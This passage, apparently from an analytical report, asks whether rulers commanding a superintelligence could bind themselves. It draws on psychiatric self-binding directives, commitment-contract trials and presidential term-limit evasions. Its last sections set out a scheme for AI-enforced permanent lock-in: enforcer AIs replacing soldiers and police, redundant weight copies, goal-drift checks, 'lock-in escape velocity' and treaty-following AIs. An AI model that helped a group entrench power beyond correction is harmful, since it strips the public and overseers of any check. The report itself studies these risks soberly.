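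The kind of order a commander wants to give the superintelligence may hint at the commander's character. Narcissists have little reason to fear their own future judgment, and would probably rather bind everyone else. A council that accepts real limits on its own acts is somewhat more reassuring, but a wish to preserve all its values forever offers no such reassurance, because a council of zealots would want the same.

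### What a commander can name in advance

Temptations are easier to predict than changes of conviction. The council can expect its members to want more for themselves and take bolder risks as their options grow. It can forbid particular acts, such as taking public money or extending its own rule, without knowing what its members will later believe.

It can also refuse new powers. In Bendahan's second experiment, the leaders with growing power had an estimated 20% chance of choosing selfishly in all five opening rounds. This rose to 25% after they gained followers and 39% after they gained the more lucrative option. A rule denying them that option would have stopped them from using it, even if their views had changed. The council's equivalent might be a ban on creating a secret police force.

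Changes in moral belief are much harder to name in advance. If a 45-year-old council member tries to list the convictions he will regard as prejudices at 60, the list will probably be too short.

A council that distrusts its future self should therefore partly distrust its present self as well. If power strengthens traits that people already have, the council may already have a milder form of the fault it fears, and that fault may influence how it writes the order. A vain council, for example, might exempt leaders whom the country "cannot spare". And if its members now reject some of what they believed ten years ago, they should expect to later reject some of what they believe now, perhaps for good reasons.

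People may be unreliable about which values are final and still be good judges of self-dealing, provided they have nothing to gain from it yet. About 97% of the Swiss students rejected the selfish split when they did not know who would lead, but many of them chose it once they could profit. The council should therefore write its limits before it takes command, and ideally before anyone knows who will sit on it.

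Even then, its members would be guessing about a situation that nobody has been in. The first people to command a superintelligence will have no earlier episode to go by, unlike a patient who has relapsed three times and can describe what the next relapse will look like.

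## What Ulysses contracts have done for patients and for people changing habits

Psychiatric patients can draw on earlier episodes when they write a Ulysses contract, also called a self-binding directive. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, these directives differ from ordinary advance instructions because patients cannot revoke them in the circumstances they were written for.

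### A Dutch directive, step by step

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with a law on self-binding directives. The first version took effect in 2008 and the current one in January 2020. Suppose a teacher with bipolar disorder has had three manic episodes. Each time she stopped sleeping, threw away her medication and spent her savings, insisting that she had never felt better.

A patient has to write the directive while she is well. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), which compares Dutch, German and English law, explains that a Dutch patient must be at least 16 and mentally competent, and must write the directive with the professional treating her. An independent physician has to confirm her competence. A relative or patient advocate may help, according to a patient leaflet from GGZ Oost Brabant, a mental health provider.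 The patient, her care coordinator and the medical director then sign the directive.

The directive must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment, the treatment itself, how long it may last and when it must stop. The teacher might write that if she goes three nights without sleep and refuses her pills, staff should admit her and give her a particular drug for at most four weeks. The earlier law (Staatsblad, 2006) allowed no more than six weeks.

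When the next episode comes, the care coordinator will usually notice first. The Dutch government's *Memorie van toelichting* (Internetconsultatie.nl), an explanatory memorandum on a draft bill to amend the law, describes the steps that follow. The coordinator checks whether the teacher's condition matches her description and whether she meets the ordinary criteria for compulsory care. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) lists these criteria as a mental disorder, a resulting risk of harm, and treatment that is proportionate and a last resort. An independent psychiatrist then examines her, the medical director reviews the plan, the public prosecutor petitions a civil judge, and the judge decides. Of these five, the psychiatrist, the prosecutor and the judge had no part in writing the directive.

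If the teacher protests, the outcome depends mainly on whether she can still reasonably weigh her own interests. If she can't, the earlier directive normally prevails. If she can, staff must respect her refusal unless her life is in danger or she poses a serious risk to others. She can also change or withdraw the directive whenever she is competent. Dutch law therefore does not let a patient's earlier self simply overrule an equally competent later self, which is what the council wants its order to do.

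The compulsory treatment should end at the point set in the directive. The directive itself can last much longer because the law sets no maximum. Patients can, however, include an expiry date.

In the Netherlands, a patient's advance request for treatment binds doctors more firmly than an advance refusal does. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, a comparison of three European countries, found that Dutch doctors may override an advance refusal if the patient meets the criteria for compulsory care.

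The procedure's main weakness is that it is slow. The judge has three working days to rule on a petition, but Scholten and colleagues found that the whole process can take over four weeks, whereas a patient can become severely ill within days. The draft bill would create a shorter procedure and let staff treat the patient for up to three working days while the judge considers the petition, using only the treatments listed in the directive. If someone disputed the directive so seriously that the judge needed another expert, the case would go through the ordinary procedure.

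### What people with bipolar disorder think

In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a survey about advance decisions to 20,134 people. Gergel, Das and colleagues analysed the answers in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021). Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea, 10% did not and 13% were undecided. Among the 565 whose written explanations were clear enough to analyse, 82% were in favour.

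These figures may overstate support, because only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire and the question began by telling them that some people think self-binding is a good idea. But many respondents knew the subject from experience. Of those who explained their answers, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and about a third had been detained there. Past detention was somewhat more common among supporters (36%) than among opponents (25%), so being detained had not turned most of these people against self-binding.

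Among supporters, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. One said they want to die when depressed but not when well. Another had given staff permission to detain them and felt that this "gives back the power to me". Only 13% of supporters mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide. Most respondents seemed to assume that staff would use a directive only once the patient had lost the ability to decide about treatment.

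About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as a directive going out of date. Two fifths thought their wishes when ill could still be valid, and the same share objected that being overruled would violate their rights or dignity. One opponent, who had a controlling family, was daunted by being committed to a directive forever.

Another opponent enjoyed mania, got a lot done during it, and thought depression caused far more destructive behaviour. This person expected psychiatrists to press for a directive that covered both. A council might have a similar disagreement with its later self about whether the later state is a problem at all.

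### When patients use them

Few people have used a legally binding directive. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven Dutch patients who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Several described benefits. A psychologist recalled a patient whose directive asked for medication as soon as possible, because waiting could double her hospital stay. The policy expert said that for some people, just having a directive gave them enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily.

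They also described failures at nearly every step. Some crises developed too fast for the procedure. In one case, hospital staff learned only after a week that a patient had asked for immediate medication. Another patient's directive allowed "a bit of excitement", and the patient found it hard to say when excitement became hypomania, a milder form of mania. One patient's sister warned the clinic that things were going wrong. Staff had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing, but within weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

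A superintelligence could easily solve the problems of speed and lost paperwork, and it could watch for warning signs more closely than any clinic. But it would still have to decide how much excitement is too much. The patient whose sister had raised the alarm dealt with this partly by adding detail to the directive after each episode, including which drugs had helped. The council couldn't improve a permanent order this way.

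These interviews are weak evidence that directives improve patients' health, because people who have chosen a directive, and the staff who helped them, are likely to favour the idea. Scholten and colleagues cite research showing that ordinary psychiatric advance directives significantly reduce involuntary admissions, but these directives lack the self-binding clause. Nauta and Meynen report that the 2020 law as a whole has not yet reduced coercion, but too few patients have a directive for this to be much evidence about self-binding either.

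### Contracts to quit smoking, save money and exercise

Economists have tested a simpler kind of self-binding called a commitment contract, in which people agree to lose money, or access to it, if they break a promise to themselves. Researchers can measure the results more reliably because they can offer these contracts to some people at random.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account. Those who accepted deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the money went to charity. Only 11% accepted, but smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't. The effect persisted in surprise tests at 12 months, after the contract had ended. Giné and colleagues disclosed that Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers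 commitment contracts online.

About two thirds of the people who signed the contract still failed the test, and they lost an average of 277 pesos. Of every 100 smokers offered the account, about 11 signed up and about four of those passed.

*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) found a similar split in a savings experiment with 913 low-income people, also in the Philippines. Everyone received a free ordinary account and a personal savings plan. Half were then offered a contract that required regular deposits, with a penalty they chose themselves, and 27% accepted. By the time people needed the money, the offer had raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, or about three days' wages. But 55% of those who signed defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage.

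John thinks the most likely explanation for the defaults is that many people chose penalties too small to change their behaviour. Bad luck is a weaker explanation, because more than half of the defaults came immediately after people opened the account, and most people who didn't default then completed their plans in full. People who better understood their own lack of self-control were less likely to sign, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less. Partly understanding this weakness may therefore be worse than not recognising it at all, because it leads people to sign a contract without knowing how strong it needs to be.

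John offered another quarter of the participants an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a chosen date or amount. This account was more popular, and 42% accepted it, but 79% of those who did never made another deposit. Those of them who had chosen an amount instead of a date could not withdraw their opening balance, and the bank's fees for inactive accounts eventually used it up. A binding order that ends only when some goal is met could trap a commander in the same way.

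John also reviewed other trials and found that low success rates were common:

| Contract | Accepted the offer | Followed through after accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit lost if a smoker fails a nicotine test | 11% | 34% |
| Regular savings deposits, with a chosen penalty | 27% | 45% |
| Prepaid doctor's visits for high blood pressure | about 14% | 34% attended at least one |
| Pledge never to go 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% |

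John warns that people who miss a target may still have benefited from trying. Branch and Mosenkis's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* describes one exception, in which workers in India could choose a daily output target and receive only half their usual rate if they missed it. They met their targets 97% of the time, apparently because they set them low and used them to keep from going home early. Branch and Mosenkis suggest that commitments may be better at preserving good behaviour than at achieving something new. This is encouraging for a council that wants to keep obeying a rule it already obeys.

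A more basic doubt is whether people who ask to be bound know what they are asking for. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) reports a gym attendance experiment with 1,248 participants. Demand for contracts to exercise more was high, and the contracts did increase exercise. But about half of the people who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. It is hard to see how both contracts could correct the same weakness.

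Whether people accepted a contract also had little to do with how much self-control they lacked, or thought they lacked. When the researchers told participants about the problem of changing preferences, demand for the contracts fell. Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering the contracts left people worse off overall, and that paying people for each visit would have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently. A council's wish to be bound is therefore weak evidence that it needs binding, or that it has chosen the right order.

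In most of these trials, people could get out of a bad contract by paying a penalty of a few days' wages at most. An order enforced by a superintelligence would remove this option. The success rate would rise to 100% because nobody could default, but people who had made the wrong promise would also have to keep it.

### What a permanent order could copy

The safest of these devices last a short time, start at a named trigger, have someone independent to check the trigger, and end automatically. These conditions are inferred from very different cases, and none of the studies tested all four separately. The main advantage of a short contract is that a mistake does less harm. The evidence that shorter is better is otherwise mixed. In *Physical activity after commitment lotteries*, a trial in six company gyms, overweight adults could claim lottery prizes only if they had met their attendance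 goals. A year after the start, people who had only weekly lotteries for 13 weeks did no better than the control group. Those who also had a longer-term lottery at 26 weeks still did better than the control group, though their attendance had declined.

A permanent order to preserve the council's moral values fails the first and last conditions by definition. It also lacks a reliable trigger. The teacher can name sleeplessness and refusing her pills, which are signs of illness whatever she believes at the time. The council's only sign would be that its members disagree with their earlier selves, which would happen whether their values had been corrupted or corrected.

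An independent check would not solve this. In the Dutch procedure, a judge can assess the teacher's ability to decide without judging whether her decision is right. But a council member who now thinks that the suffering of enemies does not count could pass any test of mental competence, so the checker would have to rule on the moral question itself. The checker would then face the AI judge's problem of whose values to use as the standard.

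Some writers discuss contracts that bind competent people. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes contracts that usually take effect when the patient is probably still legally competent. But Gergel and colleagues call a model that ignores competence the most controversial, and most of their respondents seemed to have a different model in mind, so their support for self-binding can't be applied to the council's order.

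The teacher will also recover, and can then decide whether the treatment was right and rewrite her directive. Nobody expects a person to recover from a sincere change of moral belief. Dementia is a closer parallel in this respect, because the patient does not recover and review the instructions she wrote.

The council's promise to leave office does much better. It has a date, names an act that outsiders can recognise, and can lapse once the members have gone and no longer control the AI. Like the Indian workers' targets, it holds them only to a standard they already accept. It still needs an equivalent of the Dutch judge, someone the members cannot replace who can rule on whether they are breaking the promise.

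## How presidents escape term limits

Presidential term limits are a close historical counterpart to the council's promise to leave office on a fixed date. Most presidential constitutions have them, and they matter only when a president wants to stay. They are therefore the best-documented case of leaders facing a rule meant to hold against their later wishes.

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) traced 234 incumbents in 106 countries whose terms were due to expire between 2000 and August 2018. About a third of those who reached the end of their terms tried to stay in office, and about two thirds of those who tried succeeded. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried.

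### Counting the attempts

Each case in the count is a year in which a president's last permitted term was due to end. A president who won an extension and later reached the new limit appears twice, as Colombia's Álvaro Uribe does. China abolished Xi Jinping's term limit in 2018, but he does not appear because his term still had years to run.

Versteeg and colleagues wrote a memo on each country from news reports and scholarship, recording whether the president tried to stay past the term limit, how, and why any attempt failed. Identifying failed attempts took some judgment. They always counted a bill or a court case. For vaguer proposals, they asked whether the president had taken concrete steps and whether the idea had caused unrest. They counted Zambia's Frederick Chiluba, who backed an amendment and dropped it only the day before it was due in parliament. They left out Argentina's Cristina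 Fernández de Kirchner because she never acted on her supporters' suggestion of a third term. This method would miss presidents who quietly sounded out their allies and gave up, so more presidents probably wanted to stay than the study counted.

The count came to 60 attempts, six of them meant to help a past or future president instead of the incumbent. Sixty is about a quarter of 234, but the figure of a third presumably leaves out presidents who died, resigned or lost power before their terms ended.

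| Main route | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Get a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

All 16 attempts to abolish the term limit by amendment succeeded, but 11 of the 15 attempts to add a single term failed. Those failures make amendment look riskier on average than most of the other routes. Versteeg and colleagues think the difference reflects the president's strength, since a president strong enough to abolish the limit has no reason to settle for one more term. If so, term limits were least effective against the strongest presidents, who most needed limiting.

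### Staying within the law

None of the 60 attempts involved simply ignoring the constitution. Leaders had done that at least nine times between 1870 and 1993. Versteeg and colleagues say this changed because modern autocrats hold elections and keep legislatures and courts to look legitimate, and openly breaking the constitution would undermine that. In 46 of the 60 cases, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election.

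Some presidents have argued that their first term did not count toward the limit. Burundi's constitution let the people elect a president for five years, renewable once. Pierre Nkurunziza argued that his first term did not count because parliament had chosen him. The Constitutional Court agreed, after its vice president had fled the country citing death threats. Africa in Fact's *The constitutional coup* describes Namibia's Sam Nujoma using much the same argument earlier, in the late 1990s.

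In 2009 Nicaragua's Supreme Court held that the country's presidential term limit violated President Daniel Ortega's right to take part in politics on equal terms, and that barring him from re-election would cause his "political death". Honduras had one of the harshest term limits anywhere, with a clause that removed from office anyone who proposed changing it. In 2009 the army expelled President Manuel Zelaya over a planned referendum that his opponents saw as a step towards re-election. In 2015 the Honduran Supreme Court struck down the limit, mainly on human rights grounds.

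Many legal scholars had hoped that courts would defend term limits, largely because Colombia's Constitutional Court did so in 2010. It stopped Uribe from seeking a third term, although some reports put his approval at 90%, and he stepped down. Versteeg and colleagues found no other national court that had succeeded in this. Courts played some part in about 30% of the successful attempts to evade term limits, usually by approving the president's argument.

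Niger's constitution barred any amendment to the presidential term limit, and in 2009 the Constitutional Court ruled against President Mamadou Tandja's referendum on extending his rule. Tandja replaced the judges, governed by decree and held the referendum anyway. Soldiers overthrew him six months later. He had claimed emergency powers under the constitution but lacked the parliamentary approval it required, so "never ignoring the constitution" includes some cases where the president's legal justification was very weak.

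Using the courts to remove a term limit failed only once, in Guyana. The country's appeal court struck down the limit in a case brought to help a former president, but the Caribbean Court of Justice, a regional court whose judges sit outside Guyana, reversed the decision. One case is weak evidence, but it is another reason to want an outside judge, as in the Dutch procedure.

### Where limits hold

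An earlier and longer record is more encouraging. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) goes back to 1875 and identifies 352 leaders who served until their limit and so had the chance to overstay. Of these, 89 tried and 71 succeeded. Among leaders who had taken office in a democracy, 15 of 160 overstayed, or about 9%. Among the others, 56 of 192 did, or 29%.

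Ginsburg and colleagues conclude that limits work surprisingly well in democracies. They used a fairly loose definition of democracy, which if anything makes the low figure more impressive. Despite their different tones, both studies find that limits hold much better in established democracies. But neither can show how much of this is due to the limits themselves. American presidents left after two terms for well over a century without any written rule. In a country with strong parties, a free press and a habit of rotation, most presidents might leave on time even without a formal limit.

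Ginsburg and colleagues suggest treating a term limit as a default rule, which applies unless enough people agree to set it aside. Suppose being in office adds 10 percentage points to a president's vote, and amending the constitution takes two thirds of the vote in a referendum. A president with 62% support would have to leave, even though 52% would have backed him without that advantage. One with 70% support could change the rule and stay.

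This works like the penalty in Lohmann's escape clause, except that it depends on popularity. It has a similar weakness, because a ruler who controls the press and frightens his opponents can produce the required support. People also hide their real opinions from such rulers, sometimes well enough to mislead them. Versteeg and colleagues give this as one reason why presidents who thought they had the votes faced huge protests.

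### Leaders who had accepted the limit

Most presidents inherit their term limit. A president's case most resembles a commander's binding order when the president agreed to the limit or was in office while others wrote it.

Evo Morales oversaw the writing of Bolivia's 2009 constitution, which allowed two consecutive terms. To get the opposition to allow the vote on it, he reportedly promised not to run again in 2014. In 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled that his years in office before 2009 did not count, and he ran and won. He then asked voters in a referendum to let him run once more, and they narrowly refused. In 2017 the court removed the limits, which appeared in four articles of the constitution. The judges decided that the drafters had never really wanted limits and had accepted them only as a compromise.

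Tajikistan's term limit was part of the 1997 settlement that ended the civil war between President Emomali Rahmon's side and an Islamist opposition. The settlement held presidents to a single seven-year term so that the opposition would have a chance at the office. A referendum in 2003 gave Rahmon up to two more terms, and another in 2016 abolished the limit. This is the problem of the council's amnesty seen from the other side, because Rahmon's rivals had laid down their arms partly in return for a promise that he could later get voters to cancel.

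Rwanda adopted its term limit in 2003, when Paul Kagame was already president, and gave it extra protection by requiring a three-quarters vote in both chambers of parliament and a referendum to change it. In 2015, some 3.6 million of the country's roughly six million voters signed petitions asking Kagame to stay. Parliament overwhelmingly approved the change, and more than 98% voted for it in the referendum. Kagame kept quiet until the referendum was over and then accepted, saying, "I don't think that what we need is an eternal leader." The new rules let him stay until 2034.

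Uganda's Yoweri Museveni had ruled for nine years when the country adopted a constitution with a presidential term limit in 1995. Parliament removed the term limit in 2005. The constitution still barred anyone over 75 from being president, which would have kept Museveni out of the 2021 election, so parliament removed the age limit in 2017.

Power may have changed these men, but nobody can tell from the outside whether Morales meant his promise when he made it. Leaders also have reasons to accept a limit they do not intend to keep. Ginsburg and colleagues speculate that autocrats adopt limits to persuade their rivals that waiting for a turn is better than fighting. The rivals in Bolivia and Tajikistan had no way to tell whether a leader's promise was sincere or only useful to him, and they needed one.

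### The record since then

The same methods still work. In October 2025, lawmakers in Djibouti voted to remove the age limit for presidents, which let Ismail Omar Guelleh, in office since 1999, run for a sixth term. Freedom House (2026) groups this with Museveni's case, and the other current tactics it lists include postponing elections and moving to another post.

*The Threat to Latin American Term Limits* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, lists El Salvador with Bolivia, Honduras and Nicaragua as countries where human rights arguments have weakened presidential term limits. In 2025, El Salvador's legislature removed the limit from the constitution altogether, so President Nayib Bukele can run as often as he likes.

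In the United States, no one can be elected president more than twice. This rule took effect in 1951, according to CREW's *Presidential term limits and the 22nd Amendment*. President Donald Trump, now in his second term, has repeatedly raised the idea of a third. In August 2026 he said that he would "love to run, but the law is very strong", according to Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked* (2026). He did not answer when a reporter asked whether that meant no. Two months earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon had promised "a couple of alternatives" and said, "We'll see what the definition of 'term limit' is."

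Several legal experts told Roll Call that the idea would not survive serious scrutiny. But the amendment limits how often a person can be elected, rather than directly limiting how long they can serve. As Versteeg and colleagues recount, the law professor Akhil Reed Amar argued in 2008 that a president could hold power for up to 16 years by trading places with the vice president.

Evading term limits can also do damage beyond extending a president's time in office. Elkins's *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle* (2021) argues that breaking the rules destabilises a constitution, which makes the next breach easier. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) links evasions to later military coups and warns against seeing the soldiers as reformers. In Chad, Gabon, Sudan and Zimbabwe, the coup leaders came from the old regime or had worked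 closely with it.

### Making it easier to leave

A permanent ban on returning to office gives a president very little reason to obey it. If he obeys, he will certainly lose power and might at best improve his reputation. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, call this the end game problem. They argue that making the ban harder to amend can backfire, because it pushes presidents towards other ways of staying in power, such as capturing the courts.

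One proposed solution is a weaker limit that bars only consecutive terms. A president who may come back later has more reason to leave. While he is away, he loses the advantages of office, other politicians in his party build their own following, and voters discover that the country can manage without him.

The obvious danger is a president who leaves in name only. By 2008 Vladimir Putin had served the two consecutive terms Russia allowed. He became prime minister, kept control while Dmitry Medvedev was president, and returned to the presidency in 2012. Dixon and Landau therefore want rules against governing through relatives and close associates, and incentives for former presidents to move into non-partisan roles. But stand-ins are less reliable than Putin's success suggests. Kenya's Daniel arap Moi picked an inexperienced successor in 2002 because he thought the man could "be guided".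 Senior members left his party, and the opposition won.

For the council, the outcome would depend on who controls the AI during the gap. If the five members kept control, they would still hold power while out of office, as Putin did when Medvedev was president, and the AI would be far more loyal than Medvedev. If they handed it over, their successors could use it to block their return. The hope of returning would then give the members no reason to leave, unless the AI also held the successors to the rule.

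Leaders may try to stay in office out of fear as much as ambition. Baturo, in *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Term Limits*, found that whether they try depends on how much money the office brings in and on their worries about immunity and status after leaving. This complicates the case against protecting council members from prosecution. Protection that starts only after a member leaves, and covers only their lawful acts, might make members more willing to leave.

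Another option is to let people change the limit, but never for their own benefit. Bolivia's 1880 constitution had such a rule, and Ginsburg and colleagues suggest that it might work better than a clause like Honduras's. In South Korea, for example, many people think a single five-year term is too short to govern well, but none of their numerous proposals to change it would give the sitting president a second term.

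This may be the most useful idea here for the council. Its AI could accept a longer term for whoever governs next but refuse one for the five current members. It would only have to judge whether the members stood to gain, not whether their arguments were good. The rule would sometimes block a justified extension, such as when a crisis really did require the current members to stay. It would also fail if the members could choose successors who took orders from them.

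Ginsburg and colleagues also consider reducing a president's powers with each additional term, but they worry that a long-serving president has informal power that no constitution can take away. An AI might make such reductions more practical, because a council that rules through an AI has much less informal power if the AI stops taking its orders on, say, policing after the fifth year.

### What a superintelligent enforcer would change

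If each of these countries had had a superintelligence with orders to make the president leave on time, it could have closed several of the routes.

Presidents who delay elections rely on a factual claim. Angola's civil war ended in 2002, but President José Eduardo dos Santos put off elections until 2012, always saying the country needed more time to prepare. An AI could have checked whether that was true and organised a vote. It could also have protected Burundi's judges from threats. In Malawi, President Bakili Muluzi bribed politicians and still fell three votes short of abolishing his term limit. An AI could have exposed the bribes.

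Restarted counts and stand-ins would be harder to block, but careful wording could deal with most of them. An order could count a person's years in power under any constitution, and it could refer to control instead of office. In 2011, Guatemala's Supreme Court similarly barred the president's wife from running because she had divorced him to get round a ban on close relatives.

An AI ordered to uphold Rwanda's constitution would have had no obvious reason to block the amendment that let Kagame run again, because the petitions, the votes in parliament and the referendum all followed the rules. It would then have enforced the new limit as faithfully as the old one. To stop Kagame, it would have needed orders to protect the original text even from changes approved by parliament and the voters. The same orders in South Korea would stop the country from adopting a longer term for future presidents.

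The people the AI was restraining could also reinterpret the order if the AI relied on them to explain it. For example, a council could tell it that "leaving office" had always meant leaving the building. An AI that relied on its own reading would prevent this, but it would then hold the same power of interpretation that Bolivia's judges had.

Somebody with authority over the enforcer would have to want these routes closed before the leader had a reason to object. Where presidents escaped their limits, the people who could have stopped them often helped them instead. Legislators passed the amendments, judges accepted the arguments, and in some countries large majorities voted in favour. On the council, only the five members whom the AI would restrain can give it orders.

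They would also lose the protection that has worked best, which is resistance from other people. Of the 15 amendment attempts that failed, 12 met unexpected resistance, mostly from protesters, churches, unions and opposition parties. In two others the president's own party turned against him, and only in Colombia did a court stop the amendment. When Burkina Faso's Blaise Compaoré tried to extend his 27-year rule in 2014, crowds burned the parliament building and the army made him resign. A council with an obedient superintelligence would have little to fear from crowds or an army, so perhaps nobody could stop it from using a loophole in its order.

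The comparison with presidents is also imperfect. Ginsburg and colleagues describe a term limit as a precommitment by the whole political community, which binds itself, like Ulysses, against the temptation to keep a popular leader. The record is therefore better evidence of how well societies can bind their leaders than of how well people can bind themselves. In one way it is too pessimistic a guide for the council, whose members at least start out wanting the limit.

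The comparison is too optimistic in two other ways. Presidents kept to legal forms because they needed judges, legislators, voters and foreign donors to go along with them. The council would not need these groups, so it might not bother with a legal pretext. Term limits are also among the clearest rules a constitution can contain, because applying them only requires counting terms, while the council's clause on torture is much more open to argument.

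## How a superintelligence could enforce a binding order

Presidents mostly escaped their term limits by winning over, replacing or frightening the people whose job was to enforce them. A council with an obedient superintelligence could try to take people out of that job altogether. Finnveden and colleagues worked out how a regime might do this, and MacAskill condensed their scheme into four steps. He imagines a power with no serious rivals that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely:

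1. Train an AI to understand the constitution, and make enforcing it the AI's goal.
2. Give the AI the power to enforce it. The AI could run the country itself, or every military and police AI could obey the constitution and refer disputes to it.
3. Store copies of the AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) in several places.
4. Reload the original AI from time to time, and have it check whether the AIs now doing the work still have the goals they started with.

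### What each step guards against

The training guards against ambiguity and forgetting. A written text records only a little of what its writers meant. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, nobody can now work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology. The council's AI could spend months with the five members before the order took effect, asking them about borderline cases such as solitary confinement. It could store their answers and reasons, and use these to judge cases they never discussed. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them directly.

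Giving power to the AI guards against revolt, because once AIs have replaced soldiers, police and power station workers, opponents would have to attack the AI itself. The AI would also have to stop anyone from building AIs that could defeat it, even if the order was meant to restrain only five people. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme version in which one AI watches each person. In 2022, hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, and they expected the price to fall. They doubt an enforcer would need to go so far, and think it might be enough to control very destructive weapons and unauthorised space travel.

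The stored copies guard against accidents and sabotage. Suppose, for illustration, that each stored copy of a digit has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks. If the AI keeps three copies and follows the majority, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so they have to be kept in different places.

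Reloading an enforcer AI's original version guards against drift in its goals. An enforcer has to keep learning to understand the world it polices, but what it learns may change its goals as well as its knowledge. An untouched copy has learned nothing since the council approved it. In a hard case, the institution could start several such copies, give each the same facts in a different order and compare their verdicts. If the verdicts depend on the order of the facts, something other than the council's values is affecting them. For routine work, the institution could restart each AI from a tested state after every job.

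### Why earlier commitments decayed

Finnveden and colleagues list four main reasons past governments failed to last. The scheme would deal with some much better than others.

| Cause of decay | Example | What the scheme changes |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | Communist rule in the Soviet Union and China changed as leaders died | The AI does not age or need an heir |
| Revolt, often with help from inside | Burkina Faso's army made Compaoré resign | AIs do the work of soldiers and police |
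| New technology that favours new values | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A dominant enforcer can control or halt new technology |
| Foreign rivals | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | Little, unless no strong rival remains |

Rivals can weaken a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

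Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, also thinks that competition between societies is the cause least likely to disappear. He describes three ways it might. A country that developed advanced AI a few months before the others could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries. The major powers could divide up territory and agree not to attack each other. Or defending territory in space could prove much easier than attacking it. MacAskill adds that defenders' advantages have so far been temporary, since attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches.

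The scheme would prevent some changes for the better. Karnofsky notes that governments today don't freeze their societies partly because they want to improve them. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older generations die, and thinks the same may be true of moral progress. A council that used the scheme to guard against corruption would also lose this way of correcting its values.

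### Lock-in escape velocity

The council would not need a perfect enforcer on the first day. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who could very probably keep power for 10 years. They might use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40 more, and so on for still longer periods. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, after the speed a rocket needs to leave a planet without falling back.

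Whether the process lasts depends on how fast the leaders' risk of losing power falls. Suppose they have a 5% chance of losing power in each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before. They then have about a 60% chance of lasting through ten periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years if the first lasts ten years, but they will lose power eventually. If the risk also halves from one period to the next, they have about a 90% chance of never losing power.

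The leaders can also lock in more over time. A group might at first only secure its own position, and later start to fix particular laws. MacAskill thinks the American founders may even have begun such a process, if the United States goes on to win the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on their ideas.

This is a problem for the five-year order that looked safest in the earlier model. Members who remained in command could spend the five years preparing a ten-year order. A clause against permanent orders would not stop them, because no single order would be permanent. The clause would also have to forbid making each new order harder to undo than the last.

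The same process could serve a better purpose. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that a society could extend short periods of reflection into longer ones.

### Treaties between two commanders

So far the council has faced no rival, and only its members can give its AI orders. Suppose instead that a rival commander across the border also has a superintelligence. Each side would rather disarm than fight, but whoever disarms first has only the other side's promise not to attack.

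*Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative forum post, suggests that AI could solve this problem. The two sides' AIs would negotiate a deal and could then train a new AI together to enforce it. Both sides would inspect the new AI's weights, hold them in joint custody, and then give the AI control of their weapons. The post compares this to the American states setting up a federal government over themselves and giving it control of their military power.

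MacAskill describes a version without a new AI, in which both countries build all their military and police AIs to obey the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes a more modest arrangement, in which an AI agent carries out its government's instructions unless they would breach a particular treaty.

A treaty has an important advantage over an order that the council gives alone, because the rival becomes a keyholder with its own reasons to refuse if the council later asks for release. In Tajikistan, Rahmon's opponents lost most of their power over him once they had disarmed, but an AI enforcing the treaty would still have held him to his single term.

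*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. One obstacle is "type shift": the officials in charge may be replaced, or may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Even a sincere promise is therefore not very reassuring. An AI that would refuse to help with an attack, no matter who asked, would be more convincing.

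Building such a restriction would be hard. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival would also need to know that every AI it could see had the restriction and that no secret ones lacked it. An AI that refused to design weapons might still do research that led to them. It would also have to refuse to help build any successor without the same restriction. Patell and Guest warn that a restriction that overcame all these problems could lock in malicious principles as easily as good ones.

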